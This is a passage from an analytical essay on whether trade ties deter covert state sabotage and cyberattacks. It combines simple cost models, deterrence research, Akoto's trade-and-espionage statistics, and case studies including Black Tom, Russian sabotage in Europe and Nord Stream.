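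Doubling the value of the relationship only makes the attacker indifferent between attacking and holding back. It may not do even that, because the victim usually comes to depend on the relationship too. If the victim has twice as much to lose from a break, it may be half as willing to cut ties, and the attacker's loss is then 7 again. Deterrence depends on rT, the amount of business the victim would really give up. More trade increases this amount only if the victim's willingness to cut ties falls by a smaller factor than trade grows.

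Raising the attacker's share of the damage avoids this problem. With a share of 30%, the blowback cost is 12 and the total is 17, even with trade at its starting level. The victim doesn't have to identify anyone or make any sacrifice. So cross-ownership and shared systems may restrain sabotage better than a large volume of ordinary trade.

The same condition suggests that ties could limit the severity of attacks even when they don't prevent them. If the attack in the starting case did 400 in damage instead of 40, the blowback cost would be 20, which alone is more than the original benefit. A larger attack might bring a larger benefit too, but a government that wants only to delay one project gains little from the extra damage. It would also have to expect a more thorough investigation and a harsher response, so p and r would probably rise with D.

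This fits political scientist Jon Lindsay's remark, quoted by Nye, that "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else." Lindsay expected attacks to continue on important targets, though not on the most important ones.

In a real case, the values of p and r would be guesses. An attacker knows what it did, as Nye points out, but it can't be sure how good the victim's investigators and spies are. The condition also can't be used to work out how often victims actually trace hidden attacks and punish them economically.

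It also leaves out all non-economic retaliation. Nye cites a list of escalating responses, drawn up by Martin Libicki of the RAND Corporation, that runs from diplomatic and economic measures through cyberattacks to physical and nuclear force. A victim can even penalize an attacker it hasn't identified by publishing the attacker's code. Companies everywhere can then repair the flaw that the code exploits, which makes an expensive tool worthless.

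Countries that don't trade with each other can do most of these things too, so we can't learn anything about economic ties from them. But they could make ties matter more at the margin. If the attacker in the starting case also expected non-economic losses of 4, its expected losses would total 11, and a modest increase in trade would be enough to deter it.

Copeland's point about expectations applies to T, which is a prediction. If an attacker expects the victim to cut off four fifths of the relationship anyway, only 20 is left to protect, and in the starting case the attacker's total cost would drop from 7 to 3. Nye makes a similar point about Pearl Harbor. Trade with the United States didn't stop Japan from attacking in 1941, and the American export embargo was part of the cause, because Japanese leaders feared their country would be strangled if they did nothing. So a government that has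 already restricted trade to put pressure on a rival has less trade left to deter an attack.

### From open attack to sabotage

Economic ties can also cause sabotage that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose the same attacker could instead attack openly. It would gain 30 instead of 12, but it would lose 10 from the fighting, 2 from blowback as before, and the entire economic relationship.

When the relationship is worth 5, an open attack is worth 13 to the attacker (30 − 10 − 2 − 5). A hidden attack is worth 9.75, because the expected retaliation cost is just 0.25, so the attacker prefers to attack openly. When the relationship is worth 100, an open attack would leave the attacker 82 worse off, while a hidden attack is still worth 5. The more valuable trade relationship therefore leads the attacker to choose sabotage instead of open war.

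In this example, the attacker starts to prefer a hidden attack once the relationship is worth more than about 8.4. An open attack stops being worthwhile at 18, but a hidden attack remains worthwhile until the relationship is worth 200. Over that long range, more trade gradually reduces the gain from sabotage without stopping it. A researcher who counted only military disputes would miss the sabotage and conclude that trade brings peace.

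The assumption that an open attacker loses all its trade is too strong. Oneal and Russett estimated that trade is about a third lower in the year after a fatal dispute begins. If the open attacker lost only a third of the relationship, it would prefer open attack until the relationship was worth about 28, a higher threshold than if it lost all its trade. At 100, an open attack would still leave it about 15 worse off, so it would choose sabotage.

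#### The nuclear precedent

Scholars of nuclear weapons use the term "stability–instability paradox" for the idea that a stronger restraint on large wars can lead to more small ones. If two nuclear powers are both afraid to start an all-out war, each may feel safe enough to provoke the other in smaller ways because it doubts that the other will escalate.

Stability here means what Cold War scholars called crisis stability. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), by Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, explains that they used the term when one side's moves in a crisis gave the other side less incentive to do something dangerous, such as start the war. Vulnerable weapons were destabilising because they gave the other side a reason to attack.

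In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Trager (2024) tests the paradox by comparing pairs of nuclear-armed states with each other. Earlier statistical work had mostly compared nuclear states with non-nuclear ones. Moving from an unstable nuclear balance to a stable one is associated with a 950% increase in the probability of a militarized dispute. If a pair had a 1% chance of a dispute under an unstable balance, it would have a 10.5% chance under a stable one. The sample is small, since only nine states have nuclear weapons, which makes 36 pairs at most. The disputes are also open ones, so the result shows small conflicts replacing large ones but doesn't show that states switch to covert attacks.

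Lindsay and Gartzke apply the paradox to computer networks in *Coercion through Cyberspace*. *Nuclear Stability-Cyber Instability*, an article in *Small Wars Journal*, does so too, using statistical tests. Applying it to trade is a further step, and the analogy is imperfect. No government would plausibly answer a minor act of sabotage with a nuclear strike, so nuclear weapons leave small attacks almost free of risk. But a government could respond with a small economic penalty, such as blocking a few imports or banning one company, which gives trade some chance of restraining minor attacks that nuclear weapons can't. Losing trade is also much less terrible than nuclear war, so the threat of losing it deters major attacks less strongly.

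#### Pulling punches

Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Shadow of Deterrence* that a state may choose a gray-zone attack, a hostile act short of war, because it fears that anything stronger would provoke a war. In that case deterrence has partly worked, since the attack is the state's second choice, although governments often treat gray-zone attacks as a sign that deterrence has failed.

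To tell these explanations apart, the researchers ask whether a state limits its attacks more when the risk of war is greater. If it does, fear of war is probably holding it back. If its attacks are the same whatever the risk, it may simply find small attacks efficient. The same four researchers and three students apply this test to Russia in *Rethinking Deterrence in Gray Zone Conflict* (Delafield, Fishbein and colleagues, 2022).

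Estonia had belonged to NATO for three years when, by one account, Russia launched a wave of cyberattacks on it in 2007. The attacks flooded computer networks with traffic, and Estonia dealt with them through ordinary law enforcement. In Georgia, which NATO was unlikely to defend, Russia used massed conventional forces in 2008 and made no effort to hide whose they were. Ukraine fell in between because it wasn't a NATO member but bordered several countries that were. There, Russia combined the seizure of Crimea in 2014 with support for separatists and cyber campaigns. An analysis of 82 Russian interventions from 1994 to 2018 also found that Russia tended to intervene less intensely against NATO members. Where the deterrent threat was stronger, Russia shifted towards cyberattacks and attempts to interfere in elections.

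This is probably the best evidence that states substitute covert or limited means for open force, but it has weaknesses. Russia may have wanted different things in the three countries, and joining NATO isn't random, so members may differ from other countries in ways that affect how Russia treats them. Delafield and colleagues partly answer this objection by noting that Russia showed more restraint in Crimea than in Georgia, even though Crimea mattered more to Moscow because of the naval port at Sevastopol. The threat here is also military, and nobody in this research has shown that fear of losing trade has the same effect.

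Both works also warn that an attacker may escalate if a defender makes gray-zone attacks less rewarding while leaving war as attractive as before. The essay, published in January 2022, suggested that Ukraine's growing success against low-level attacks might be leading Moscow to consider a larger one. Russia launched a full-scale invasion the following month. One case can't establish the mechanism, especially since Russia had many other possible reasons to invade.

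The same danger appears in the invented example. When the relationship is worth 10, the attacker prefers the hidden attack, which is worth 9.5, to the open attack, which is worth 8. Suppose the victim promises to cut all trade with anyone it catches committing sabotage. The hidden attack is then worth only 5, so the attacker does better by attacking openly. If the relationship is worth 100, the same promise makes both kinds of attack unprofitable. So a threat to punish sabotage severely may be safe between close economic partners and risky between countries that trade very little.

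#### When sabotage can't replace war

A hidden attack can substitute for an open one only if it can achieve some of the same things. In *The Myth of Cyberwar*, Gartzke doubts that attacks through computer networks can do this. They can't conquer territory and usually can't force a government to change its policy, so he expects states to use them alongside ordinary military force and rarely in place of it.

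The objection has less force when the aim is to delay or destroy a project. An air raid and a computer virus can both wreck a centrifuge, and the virus may be cheaper. Trade is therefore more likely to turn open attacks into hidden ones when the target is a laboratory or a factory than when it is land. Kenkel and Schram (2023) observe that states in a crisis have many options between peace and war, including sanctions, cyberattacks, drone strikes and support for a rival's enemies. Models that allow only war or a settlement, as many in the trade literature do, can't show how states move among these options.

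### Sabotage instead of a preventive war

A state may want to attack a rival because it expects the rival to become stronger, even if the two have no immediate quarrel. Political scientists call a war started for this reason a preventive war. The rival could promise not to use its future strength, but it would have little reason to keep the promise once it was strong.

In *Hassling* (2021), Schram argues that low-level attacks can prevent such a war. He defines hassling as limited, costly military action that weakens a rising state and so slows the shift in power. In one of his cases, from 2007, Israel disabled Syria's air defences with a cyberattack and then bombed a nuclear reactor that Syria was secretly building. In a related draft, *When Deterrence Fails* (2020), Schram compares hassling to a steam valve because it relieves the pressure for war at a lower cost than war. He also counts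 Stuxnet as hassling.

In an invented example, two states dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war that would cost the first state 20, so war today is worth 30 to it. If it waits, its rival will complete a new weapon, and the first state's chance of winning will drop to 20%. It could then expect a settlement worth about 20, so it prefers war now. But suppose it can sabotage the weapon at a cost of 5 and keep its chance of winning at 40%. It can then expect a settlement worth 40, or 35 after the cost of the sabotage. That is more than the 30 it expects from war, so it chooses sabotage and both states avoid the fighting.

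Trade can change the alternative to sabotage from war to peace. If war would also lose the first state 40 in trade, war today is worth −10 to it, and it would rather accept its rival's rise and settle for 20. War is no longer a danger, but sabotage is still worth 35 before any retaliation, so economic ties would have to reduce that value by at least 15 to stop it. Between close trading partners, then, a government can't as easily defend sabotage as a way to avoid war, because the alternative might have been peace.

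*Hassling as Money Burning* (Liu 2021) gives a different reason why hassling might prevent war. Both states would like hassling to end permanently, but they recognise that ending it might lead to a preventive war because the rising state couldn't then appease its rival. On this view, the attacks don't have to achieve anything decisive, and the losses they involve are part of what makes them useful.

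Schram's draft also shows how being good at hassling can backfire. In 1998, after Iraq turned away weapons inspectors, the United States bombed Iraqi weapons facilities for four days. Schram suggests that Saddam Hussein came to expect more limited strikes like these if he kept obstructing inspectors, and so took risks that ended in the American invasion of 2003. A state with effective low-level weapons may embolden its rival, or make its own response so predictable that a threat of war isn't believable. Economic ties might have a similar effect, because a rising state that knows trade makes war unlikely may press on with a dangerous project and tolerate some sabotage.

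Most of Schram's examples involve bombs or soldiers, and the victims often knew who was attacking them. His argument concerns limited attacks in general, so it supports the idea that sabotage can replace war, but it doesn't show that governments prefer hidden attacks to open ones.

### A way in

Economic ties can make sabotage easier. Nye lists three main routes for a cyberattack, which are through a network, through the supply chain, and through people inside the organisation, who may be malicious or careless. Commercial relationships can open all three. A business partner may have an account on the company's network, a foreign supplier may provide parts or software updates, and foreign staff may work in the building.

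Disconnecting a target from the internet doesn't fully protect it. The Iranian centrifuges that Stuxnet destroyed weren't connected. Nye says that sophisticated attackers often reach such targets through electronic parts from factories around the world, human agents, or innocent intermediaries whose equipment has a virus.

The benefit B therefore depends partly on the ties that are supposed to deter the attack. In the invented example, suppose successful sabotage would be worth 24 and has an even chance of working, which gives the expected benefit of 12. Trade then doubles to 200, and part of the new trade is a supply contract that raises the chance of success to 80%. The expected benefit rises to 19.2. The expected damage rises from 40 to 64, which makes the blowback cost 3.2, and the retaliation cost is now 10. The attack is now worth 6 to the attacker, slightly more than the 5 it was worth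 before trade grew.

Governments have become more aware of this problem. *Tech entanglement* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described the American and Chinese technology sectors as deeply entangled in artificial intelligence, sometimes competing and sometimes collaborating. It noted that some of the Chinese partners had military connections. *Symbiosis and Strife*, from Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory that works for the American government, reports that both countries have come to see interdependencies formed in better times as vulnerabilities.

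Access through a business relationship also carries risks for the attacker. Someone who attacks over the internet can route the attack through computers in several countries, but a corrupted part in a shipment leads investigators back to a particular supplier. The supplier might be innocent, but the link would probably raise the chance of identifying the attacker. The supplier's government would also be risking that company's sales to every other foreign customer. The kind of tie probably determines whether it helps the attacker or the victim more. A shareholder loses money if the company suffers, and usually can't log in to its systems. A maintenance contract may give a supplier's staff deep access to a customer's systems while earning the supplier only a modest income that an attack would put at risk.

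Technical entanglement both restrains and encourages hidden attacks. Two countries that rely on the same software would both suffer if it failed, but each would also know the software well and might have its own engineers working on it. Brantly's proposal would therefore increase the harm to the attacker, but could also make the attack easier.

### Who counts the cost?

Governments consist of organisations with different jobs, but the arguments so far treat the attacker as a single decision-maker who weighs everything the country could gain or lose. Nye suggests that some cyber units of the People's Liberation Army may see the risks of an attack differently from China's economic agencies.

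This difference can easily decide whether an attack happens. In the invented example, an attacker that bore 30% of the damage faced a total cost of 17 against a benefit of 12, so it held back. Suppose instead that an intelligence service makes the decision and considers only a tenth of the cost, since the rest falls on investors and exporters. It weighs 1.7 against 12 and goes ahead, even though the country as a whole loses 5.

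Triton may be a case of one organisation acting without considering its country's wider relationship with the target. Soesanto quotes Andrea Kendall-Taylor, a former American intelligence officer responsible for Russia, who said that targeting Saudi Arabia was inconsistent with her understanding of Russia's geopolitical goals. But she may have misunderstood those goals, or the leadership may have approved the operation for reasons that outsiders don't know.

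Soesanto doubts that attackers always weigh costs and benefits. He describes cyber operations as messy, with frustrated operators and plans that go wrong. A team choosing its next target seems more likely to act without this calculation than a president deciding whether to disable a power grid. If so, economic ties would restrain the few attacks that a government's leaders decide on much better than the many decided at lower levels.

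Leaders also make mistakes when they do calculate. Nye notes that most European leaders in 1914 wrongly expected a short war with limited losses. Leaders can also overestimate the danger. Jervis used "self-deterrence" for cases in which states hold back because of dangers they have imagined. His example is Britain's expectation that a world war would open with Germany destroying London. Nye replies that a government's fear of harming itself may be accurate, as it was with the dollar sale in 2009. But where the fear is exaggerated, economic ties could deter sabotage even though they are worth less than leaders think.

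Secrecy makes the problem of divided government worse. China's central bank could object to selling dollars because it knew about the plan and managed the country's reserves. A government planning sabotage tells as few people as possible and has little reason to include trade officials. Those officials are the most likely to know what the country would lose, but they may not hear of the operation until the victim complains.

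## Do trading partners attack each other less in secret?

In theory, economic ties could make secret attacks either rarer or more common. The statistical evidence is mostly about cyberattacks, and much of it comes from one political scientist, William Akoto. His results suggest that what countries trade matters, and give little reason to think that more trade always brings fewer attacks. For sabotage with fire and explosives, the evidence is historical cases and some recent counts of incidents.

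### What partners sell each other

In *International trade and cyber conflict*, Akoto (2021) divides trade into two kinds. Inter-industry trade is an exchange between different industries, such as copper for aircraft. Intra-industry trade is an exchange within one industry, such as German cars for French cars. Economists often measure the difference with the Grubel–Lloyd index, which for a single industry is

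1 − |X − M| / (X + M)

where X is exports and M is imports. A country that sells its partner $60 billion of cars and buys $40 billion of cars from it scores 0.8, because most of the trade runs both ways. A country that sells $60 billion of copper and buys none scores 0.

Akoto found that inter-industry trade goes with more state-sponsored cyber attacks, while intra-industry trade goes with fewer. Each effect varies with that kind of trade's share of total trade, so a small increase in intra-industry trade may not have the same effect in every country. He reports that the results hold under a variety of controls. He also found that states with a heavy concentration of high-tech industries, such as aerospace, computers and pharmaceuticals, are more likely to engage in espionage.

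His explanation is what he calls a deficit in proprietary information, which roughly means a state lacks commercial secrets that others have. A country that exports copper and imports aircraft probably can't build a modern airliner, and stolen designs might help it start. Two countries that sell each other cars already know how to make them, so each has less to learn by breaking into the other's companies.

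Akoto also mentions the fear of losing trade, since a state caught hacking may face sanctions that hold back its economy. But this risk applies to both kinds of trade, and inter-industry trade is associated with more attacks, even though a country that can't build aircraft has a lot to lose if its supplier stops selling them. This suggests that the temptation to steal can outweigh the fear of lost trade. The link between intra-industry trade and fewer attacks may also have a cause other than trade, because rich democracies do a lot of this trade with each other and many of them are allies.

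### Whose secrets are worth stealing

Akoto's later paper, *Who spies on whom?* (2024), complicates this explanation. It compares pairs of countries worldwide by the complexity of their products, which is roughly how much specialised knowledge it takes to make them. The more two countries differ in product complexity, the less likely they are to attempt economic espionage against each other. On the traditional view, countries with different products should spy on each other most, because each has what the other lacks.

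*Secret Cyber Wars*, an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, argues that stolen plans for solar panels are of little use to a country without the factories and trained workers to make them, while a country with its own solar industry can use them at once. It therefore predicts that the main threats of economic espionage against the United States will come from countries at a similar technological level, including allies such as France, Germany and Britain as well as China and Russia.

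The two studies measure different things, so the apparent conflict between their findings may not be real. The 2021 study finds more state-sponsored cyber attacks where trade is between different industries. The 2024 study finds more economic espionage between countries that can make similar things, whether or not they sell them to each other.

The two studies might also both be right, because a country gains from stealing a secret only if it doesn't already have it and has the skill to use it. Suppose a country lacks a fraction g of the knowledge in an industry, can use a fraction 1 − g of what it steals, and would gain 100 from a complete set of secrets that it could fully use. A theft is then worth 100 × g × (1 − g). A country that lacks 10% of the knowledge gains 9, one that lacks half gains 25, and one that lacks 90% gains only 9. Theft would be most valuable to a country about halfway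 to the leaders. Neither study tests this formula, but it would explain why dependence sometimes encourages theft and sometimes doesn't.

The SolarWorld case fits this pattern well. *Blocking Exports and Raising Tariffs is a Bad Defense Against Cyber Espionage* (Akoto 2025) reports that hackers stole trade secrets from this American maker of solar panels in 2012, and that Chinese companies then used the stolen designs to develop competing products. China already had a growing solar industry, but its companies could still learn from SolarWorld.

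Akoto concludes from such cases that cutting trade with China won't protect American secrets and may put them at greater risk, because China would work harder to steal what it could no longer buy. He points out that South Africa secretly obtained nuclear weapons technology while under sanctions in the 1980s, and that Israel secretly sought military technology during the arms embargoes of the 1960s. The argument is plausible, but his statistics don't test it. They compare similar pairs of countries with dissimilar ones, and testing the argument would require following the same pair before and after its trade was cut.

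According to American University's summary, *William Akoto, Cyber Conflict as Statecraft* (2026), Akoto's most recent study used data on state-linked cyber incidents from 2000 to 2020 to examine why some states hack all the time and others only occasionally. He found that the difference is mostly capability. Building a cyber unit is expensive, so weaker states rarely sustain a campaign, while highly capable states often do and seldom stop once they have started. Trade openness did not reliably predict which states kept attacking.

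This counts against the idea that trading a lot makes a government generally peaceful online. It is weaker evidence about how a government treats any particular partner, because openness usually means a country's total trade relative to its economy, and a very open country might hack only the states it hardly trades with. Testing whether trade protects a partner would require looking at whom these states attack.

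### Damage without theft

The argument about whose secrets are worth stealing doesn't apply to sabotage. A country needs factories that can use the secrets it steals, but it can gain from sabotage simply because its rival has lost something. For example, a country with no semiconductor industry could still benefit from ruining a rival's chip factory. Countries with similar industries might be more inclined to both steal from and sabotage each other because they compete, but this is a guess.

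No published study seems to have tested whether trade reduces disruptive cyber attacks, excluding theft. Mauslein (2014), in *Three Essays on International Cyber Threats*, did compare kinds of attack. He compiled a dataset of cyber threats from 1990 to 2011 and found that different kinds have different targets. Rising income per person, for example, made a state more likely to suffer what he classes as cyber attacks and less likely to suffer cyber terrorism. His predictors were income, military size, type of government, press freedom and international conflict, but not trade. Another part of the work, on conflict between states after a loss of digital information, did account for economic interdependence.

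Mauslein's result is a good reason to study different types of cyber operation separately. If income can push two kinds of attack in opposite directions, trade might too, and a study that counts thefts and sabotage together could miss it. The Council on Foreign Relations has a tracker that lists espionage, data destruction and sabotage separately, but at its launch it held just under 200 publicly known incidents since 2005, from sixteen suspected sponsors. If a researcher divided these by type and by pair of countries, most pairs would have no recorded sabotage.

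### The attacks that never enter the data

The more serious problem, as with any record of covert action, is that these datasets leave out attacks nobody has reported. An attack has to pass three steps to be counted:

recorded attacks = real attacks × share discovered × share attributed × share made public

Economic ties could affect whether a government attacks, and whether the victim discovers the attack, attributes it and publicises it. Suppose a government attacks its trading partners and its other rivals 100 times each, and each group discovers 60 of the attacks and attributes 30. The other rivals publicise 80% of the attacks they attribute, so 24 enter the data. The trading partners publicise only 40%, because they don't want to frighten investors or upset a large customer, so 12 enter the data. A researcher would find that the government attacks its trading partners half as often as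 its other rivals, even though it attacks both equally often.

The bias can also run the other way. Companies with a lot of foreign business may pay for better security and find more intrusions, and journalists may take more interest in them. Trade could then seem to cause attacks that it only helped to reveal. Since both effects are likely, nobody can assume that the true figures are either higher or lower for partners.

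For *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity*, Oppenheimer (2024) collected data on cyberattacks by or against the governments of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. He recorded when each attack happened and when the media first reported it. He then used survival models, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to see which attacks took longest to be reported. He reasons that unreported attacks probably resemble these.

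The delay depended on whether the attacker was a state and on what the attack did. Security experts distinguish attacks on confidentiality (copying files), integrity (altering them) and availability (making a system unusable). Oppenheimer concludes that the missing attacks are least likely to come from non-state groups or to target availability. The conclusion about availability makes sense, because customers notice at once when a website goes down.

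The data probably capture obvious disruption better than hidden tampering. If a government floods a partner's bank with traffic, the attack will make the news, but subtle changes to a partner's test results may never appear in any dataset. Oppenheimer writes that his findings "cast significant doubt" on whether researchers have measured restraint accurately.

Much of the data also comes from companies that sell security. *A tale of two cybers*, which analyses public reports from security firms and independent research centres, found that the firms investigate only some threats and publish only some of what they investigate. They give priority to sophisticated attacks on prominent victims and neglect attacks on civil society groups that can't afford their services. Governments add to the uncertainty by hiring outside hackers. Akoto explains that these proxies let a sponsor deny involvement,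 and that indictments typically name the hackers or their organisations, not the state behind them.

Individual cases show more closely what the attacker stood to lose, but they have the same bias, since they too are attacks that came to light.

### German sabotage in the neutral United States

Before the First World War, Germany was one of America's most important trading partners. The British naval blockade ended most of that trade soon after the war began in 1914, although the United States stayed neutral until April 1917. American exports to Germany had almost disappeared by 1916, while exports to Britain and France had multiplied. American factories were free to sell munitions to either side, but only the Allies could collect them.

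German agents tried to stop these shipments by hiding incendiary devices on cargo ships and infecting horses bound for the Allies. Germany also secretly set up a munitions company in Connecticut, which placed large orders for machinery and powder to keep them from Allied suppliers. The most destructive attack came early on 30 July 1916 at Black Tom, a depot in the harbour at Jersey City, New Jersey, where about two million pounds of munitions were awaiting shipment. The explosion killed several people, broke windows across Manhattan and damaged the Statue of Liberty. In January 1917 a fire destroyed a munitions factory at Kingsland, also in New Jersey.

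Local authorities first suspected negligence by the companies that ran the Black Tom site. The American government knew about other German plots and had already expelled two German attachés in December 1915, but it could not prove who was responsible for the explosion. A joint German–American claims commission rejected the American case in 1930, reopened it, and held Germany responsible in 1939, 23 years after the explosion. Germany made its last compensation payment in 1979.

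The attack had almost no economic consequence for Germany at the time, because the United States had little trade with Germany left to cut. The American government seized German-owned businesses and patents after it entered the war, but it entered mainly because of German submarine attacks on shipping and would have seized them even without the sabotage.

Black Tom is a poor test of whether flourishing trade prevents sabotage, because Germany had already lost its trade with the United States. The attack fits what Copeland's point about expectations would predict. But Germany still risked a lot by attacking, including its businesses in America and, above all, American neutrality.

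The case also shows that trade can provoke sabotage, which the usual argument leaves out. Germany blew up the munitions because the United States was selling them to Germany's enemies. A country's trade with one state can make it a target for another, and this effect would be hard to detect in studies that look at each pair of countries separately.

### Russian sabotage in Europe

The European Union was Russia's largest trading partner in 2021. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, sanctions and Russian cuts in gas supplies reduced trade between them by roughly three quarters over the next few years. This drop allows a rough before-and-after comparison, which at first seems to support the idea that trade had deterred Russian sabotage.

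Trade did not prevent Russian sabotage before 2022. In October 2014 an explosion at an ammunition depot in Vrbětice, in the Czech Republic, killed two people. In April 2021 the Czech government announced that it suspected Russian military intelligence, but Moscow denied involvement. The Czech government expelled Russian diplomats and barred Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, from bidding to build a new reactor, an economic penalty that came more than six years after the explosion. Other attacks from those years may still be mistaken for accidents.

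Known attacks have become far more frequent since 2022. *The Scale of Russian Sabotage Operations Against Europe's Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a report by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, describes a campaign to destabilise European governments and undermine public support for Ukraine. The campaign began to escalate alongside the invasion. According to RFE/RL's *Huge Reported Spike in Russian Sabotage Operations*, the IISS reported that attacks on critical infrastructure had nearly quadrupled since 2023, though they slowed in the first half of 2025.

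The institute's latest count, published on 26 November 2026, covers the twelve months to September 2026. Sabotage incidents rose 16% from the year before, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year*. Arson attacks doubled from 7 to 14, and incidents with explosive devices rose from 4 to 11. The institute's percentages for these attacks imply that recorded incidents of all kinds fell from about 100 to about 90. This fits its view that Russian intelligence activity has declined overall while sabotage has grown. More than half the incidents were attacks on military industry, transport or energy.

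Other counts are quite different. The International Center for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in the Netherlands counted 151 Russian operations in Europe, planned or carried out, between February 2022 and early 2026, including only cases it could confidently attribute to Moscow (*Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022*, The Moscow Times, 2026). German security agencies recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone. The ICCT attributes only 15 operations in Germany to Russia over the whole period, fewer than the 20 in France, yet the IISS names Germany and Poland as the main targets.

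Some of the attacks used ordinary commercial routes. In 2024, parcels containing flammable magnesium compounds were sent from Lithuania and caught fire in DHL warehouses in Germany, Poland and Britain. Russian services have also recruited many of their saboteurs online, some of whom don't know what they are carrying. These recruits are cheap to hire and hard to link to Moscow, but they're amateurs, and police have caught many of them. Part of the recorded increase may reflect this shift to amateurs, because professional officers would presumably have left fewer traces.

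#### The war as a rival explanation

The war in Ukraine makes it very hard to say how much the loss of trade contributed to the rise in Russian sabotage. The invasion led to the collapse in trade, but it also gave Russia a strong new reason to attack Europe, which was arming Ukraine. We would expect more sabotage after 2022 even if trade had never restrained Russia.

The choice of targets suggests that the war in Ukraine explains the sabotage. The IISS found that most targets were in Ukraine or were connected to European efforts to supply it. The ICCT thinks the distribution of incidents between countries strongly suggests that support for Ukraine matters a great deal. Riehle, an intelligence scholar at Brunel University London, sees the operations since 2023 as a return to Soviet-era planning and thresholds for sabotage. If he is right, Russian services may be following an old doctrine for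 a confrontation with the West, and a change in trade would explain little of the sabotage.

Comparing European countries can't easily show whether trade with Russia deters sabotage, because very few either armed Ukraine while keeping that trade or cut it without helping Ukraine. Hungary, for example, kept buying large amounts of Russian oil and gas after 2022, and it isn't among the countries with high ICCT counts that The Moscow Times lists. But Hungary also refused to send weapons to Ukraine, so Russia had less reason to attack it.

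The expulsions and the extra attention from police and journalists also happened at about the same time. Even so, the loss of trade hasn't ended the reluctance to accuse Russia. According to *How Russia is waging a shadow war against the West*, governments often avoid direct accusations because they fear escalation and lack the proof to prosecute.

European governments have expelled intelligence officers, arrested suspects and closed consulates, but the IISS found that none of this has deterred Moscow, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian sabotage attacks across Europe fall short of strategic goals*. These governments had already cut most of their trade with Russia in response to the invasion, so they have much less left to threaten, and Russia couldn't expect to regain the lost trade merely by stopping the sabotage.

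### Nord Stream

On 26 September 2022, explosions in the Baltic Sea ruptured three of the four Nord Stream pipelines, which ran along the seabed from Russia to Germany. Nord Stream 1 was a good example of cross-ownership. The Russian state company Gazprom held 51%, and German, Dutch and French energy companies held the rest. Gazprom owned Nord Stream 2, but western companies had helped finance it.

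Very little trade depended on the Nord Stream pipelines when they were sabotaged in September 2022. Russia had stopped the gas through Nord Stream 1 a few weeks earlier, and Nord Stream 2 had never entered service because Germany halted its certification shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Many people in the West first suspected Russia of blowing up the Nord Stream pipelines, while President Putin blamed the United States and Britain, as DCNews recounts in *Fost ofițer ucrainean, acuzat de aruncarea în aer a conductelor Nord Stream*. Denmark and Sweden closed their investigations. German investigators focused on the *Andromeda*, a yacht that a group of divers had hired in Rostock, Germany, and found traces of underwater explosives in samples from it.

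German prosecutors accuse a Ukrainian team of carrying out the Nord Stream attack for unidentified Ukrainian state entities, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Serhii Kuznetsov, The Ukrainian Ex-Officer On Trial Over Nord Stream?*. They allege that the team placed at least four explosive devices, each weighing 14 to 27 kilograms, at a depth of 70 to 80 metres. The alleged aim was to stop the gas permanently and keep Russia from using the revenue to pay for the war, Fakti.bg reports in *Under increased security measures in Hamburg! Trial of Nord Stream explosions begins*. Ukraine denies any involvement.

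The first trial opened in Hamburg on 14 October 2026. The defendant, Serhii Kuznetsov, is a former Ukrainian officer. Italian police arrested him in August 2025, and Italy handed him over that November. Prosecutors say he led the team. They charge him with complicity in a war crime for attacking civilian infrastructure, and with causing an explosion, destroying structures and disrupting public services. He denies taking part. His lawyers argue that the evidence doesn't connect him to the attack and that the pipelines could have been a legitimate wartime target.

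The court scheduled 16 hearings up to 17 December 2026 and more in January and February 2027, but had set no date for a verdict when the trial opened. A Polish court had refused to send another suspect, Volodymyr Zhuravliov, to Germany, but Croatian police detained him in August 2026. He was awaiting extradition in October, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Germany puts Ukrainian on trial over Nord Stream sabotage*. One of Kuznetsov's lawyers told the Ukrainian outlet Babel that Gazprom has joined the Hamburg case as a civil plaintiff (*The trial of Ukrainian Serhiy Kuznetsov*).

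If the prosecutors are right, cross-ownership could not have prevented this attack, because Ukraine owned none of the pipeline and the damage fell on Gazprom and its western partners. Ukraine also had a commercial reason to dislike Nord Stream, which let Russia send gas to Germany without paying to use Ukrainian pipelines. In terms of the cost condition, Ukraine's share of the damage was therefore zero or less. Shared ownership can restrain only the owners, and other states may have more reason to destroy the project.

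Ukraine had a lot to lose from retaliation, since Germany was giving it money and weapons. But Germany has kept up its support while prosecuting individuals, and its foreign minister reaffirmed that support on 26 November 2026. Cutting off Ukraine would have helped Russia, which Germany regards as a far greater threat. A planner in Kyiv could have expected this, so the threat of losing German support may not have been very credible, even if German investigators were certain to find the culprits.

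It's harder to tell whether ownership restrained Russia. The prosecutors' account clears the majority owner, as we would expect if states avoid destroying their own property. But Russia had no obvious need for explosives, because it could stop the gas by closing a valve and had just done so. The ownership stakes were also worth much less by September 2022 than before the war, because no gas was flowing and few people expected it to resume soon. Owners have less reason to protect a shared asset when it can earn less, and a break in relations can wipe out most of its future earnings before anyone considers an attack.

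## What did the 2015 Obama–Xi hacking agreement change?

On 25 September 2015, presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither of their governments would hack companies to steal commercial secrets for its own industry. China's trade with the United States was flourishing at the time, and the American government had threatened sanctions to get the promise. Germany, by contrast, had already lost most of its trade with the United States when it blew up Black Tom. The 2015 agreement is therefore a better test of whether economic ties can restrain a covert operation, although the operation was theft rather than sabotage.

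### Pressure before the summit

According to Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, American officials had alleged for years that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had stolen hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of intellectual property and commercial data from Western companies. They also alleged that the Chinese government used this material to strengthen the military and shared it with Chinese companies.

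The United States accepted spying for national security but condemned spying to benefit companies. According to Brookings' *To hack, or not to hack?*, American agencies also collect economic intelligence, for example to uncover bribery that harms American business, but by long-standing policy they don't pass it to American companies for competitive gain. The distinction between the two kinds of spying suits a country whose companies already lead in technology and have less to gain from stolen designs. Burke writes that no Chinese leader had recognised it before 2015.

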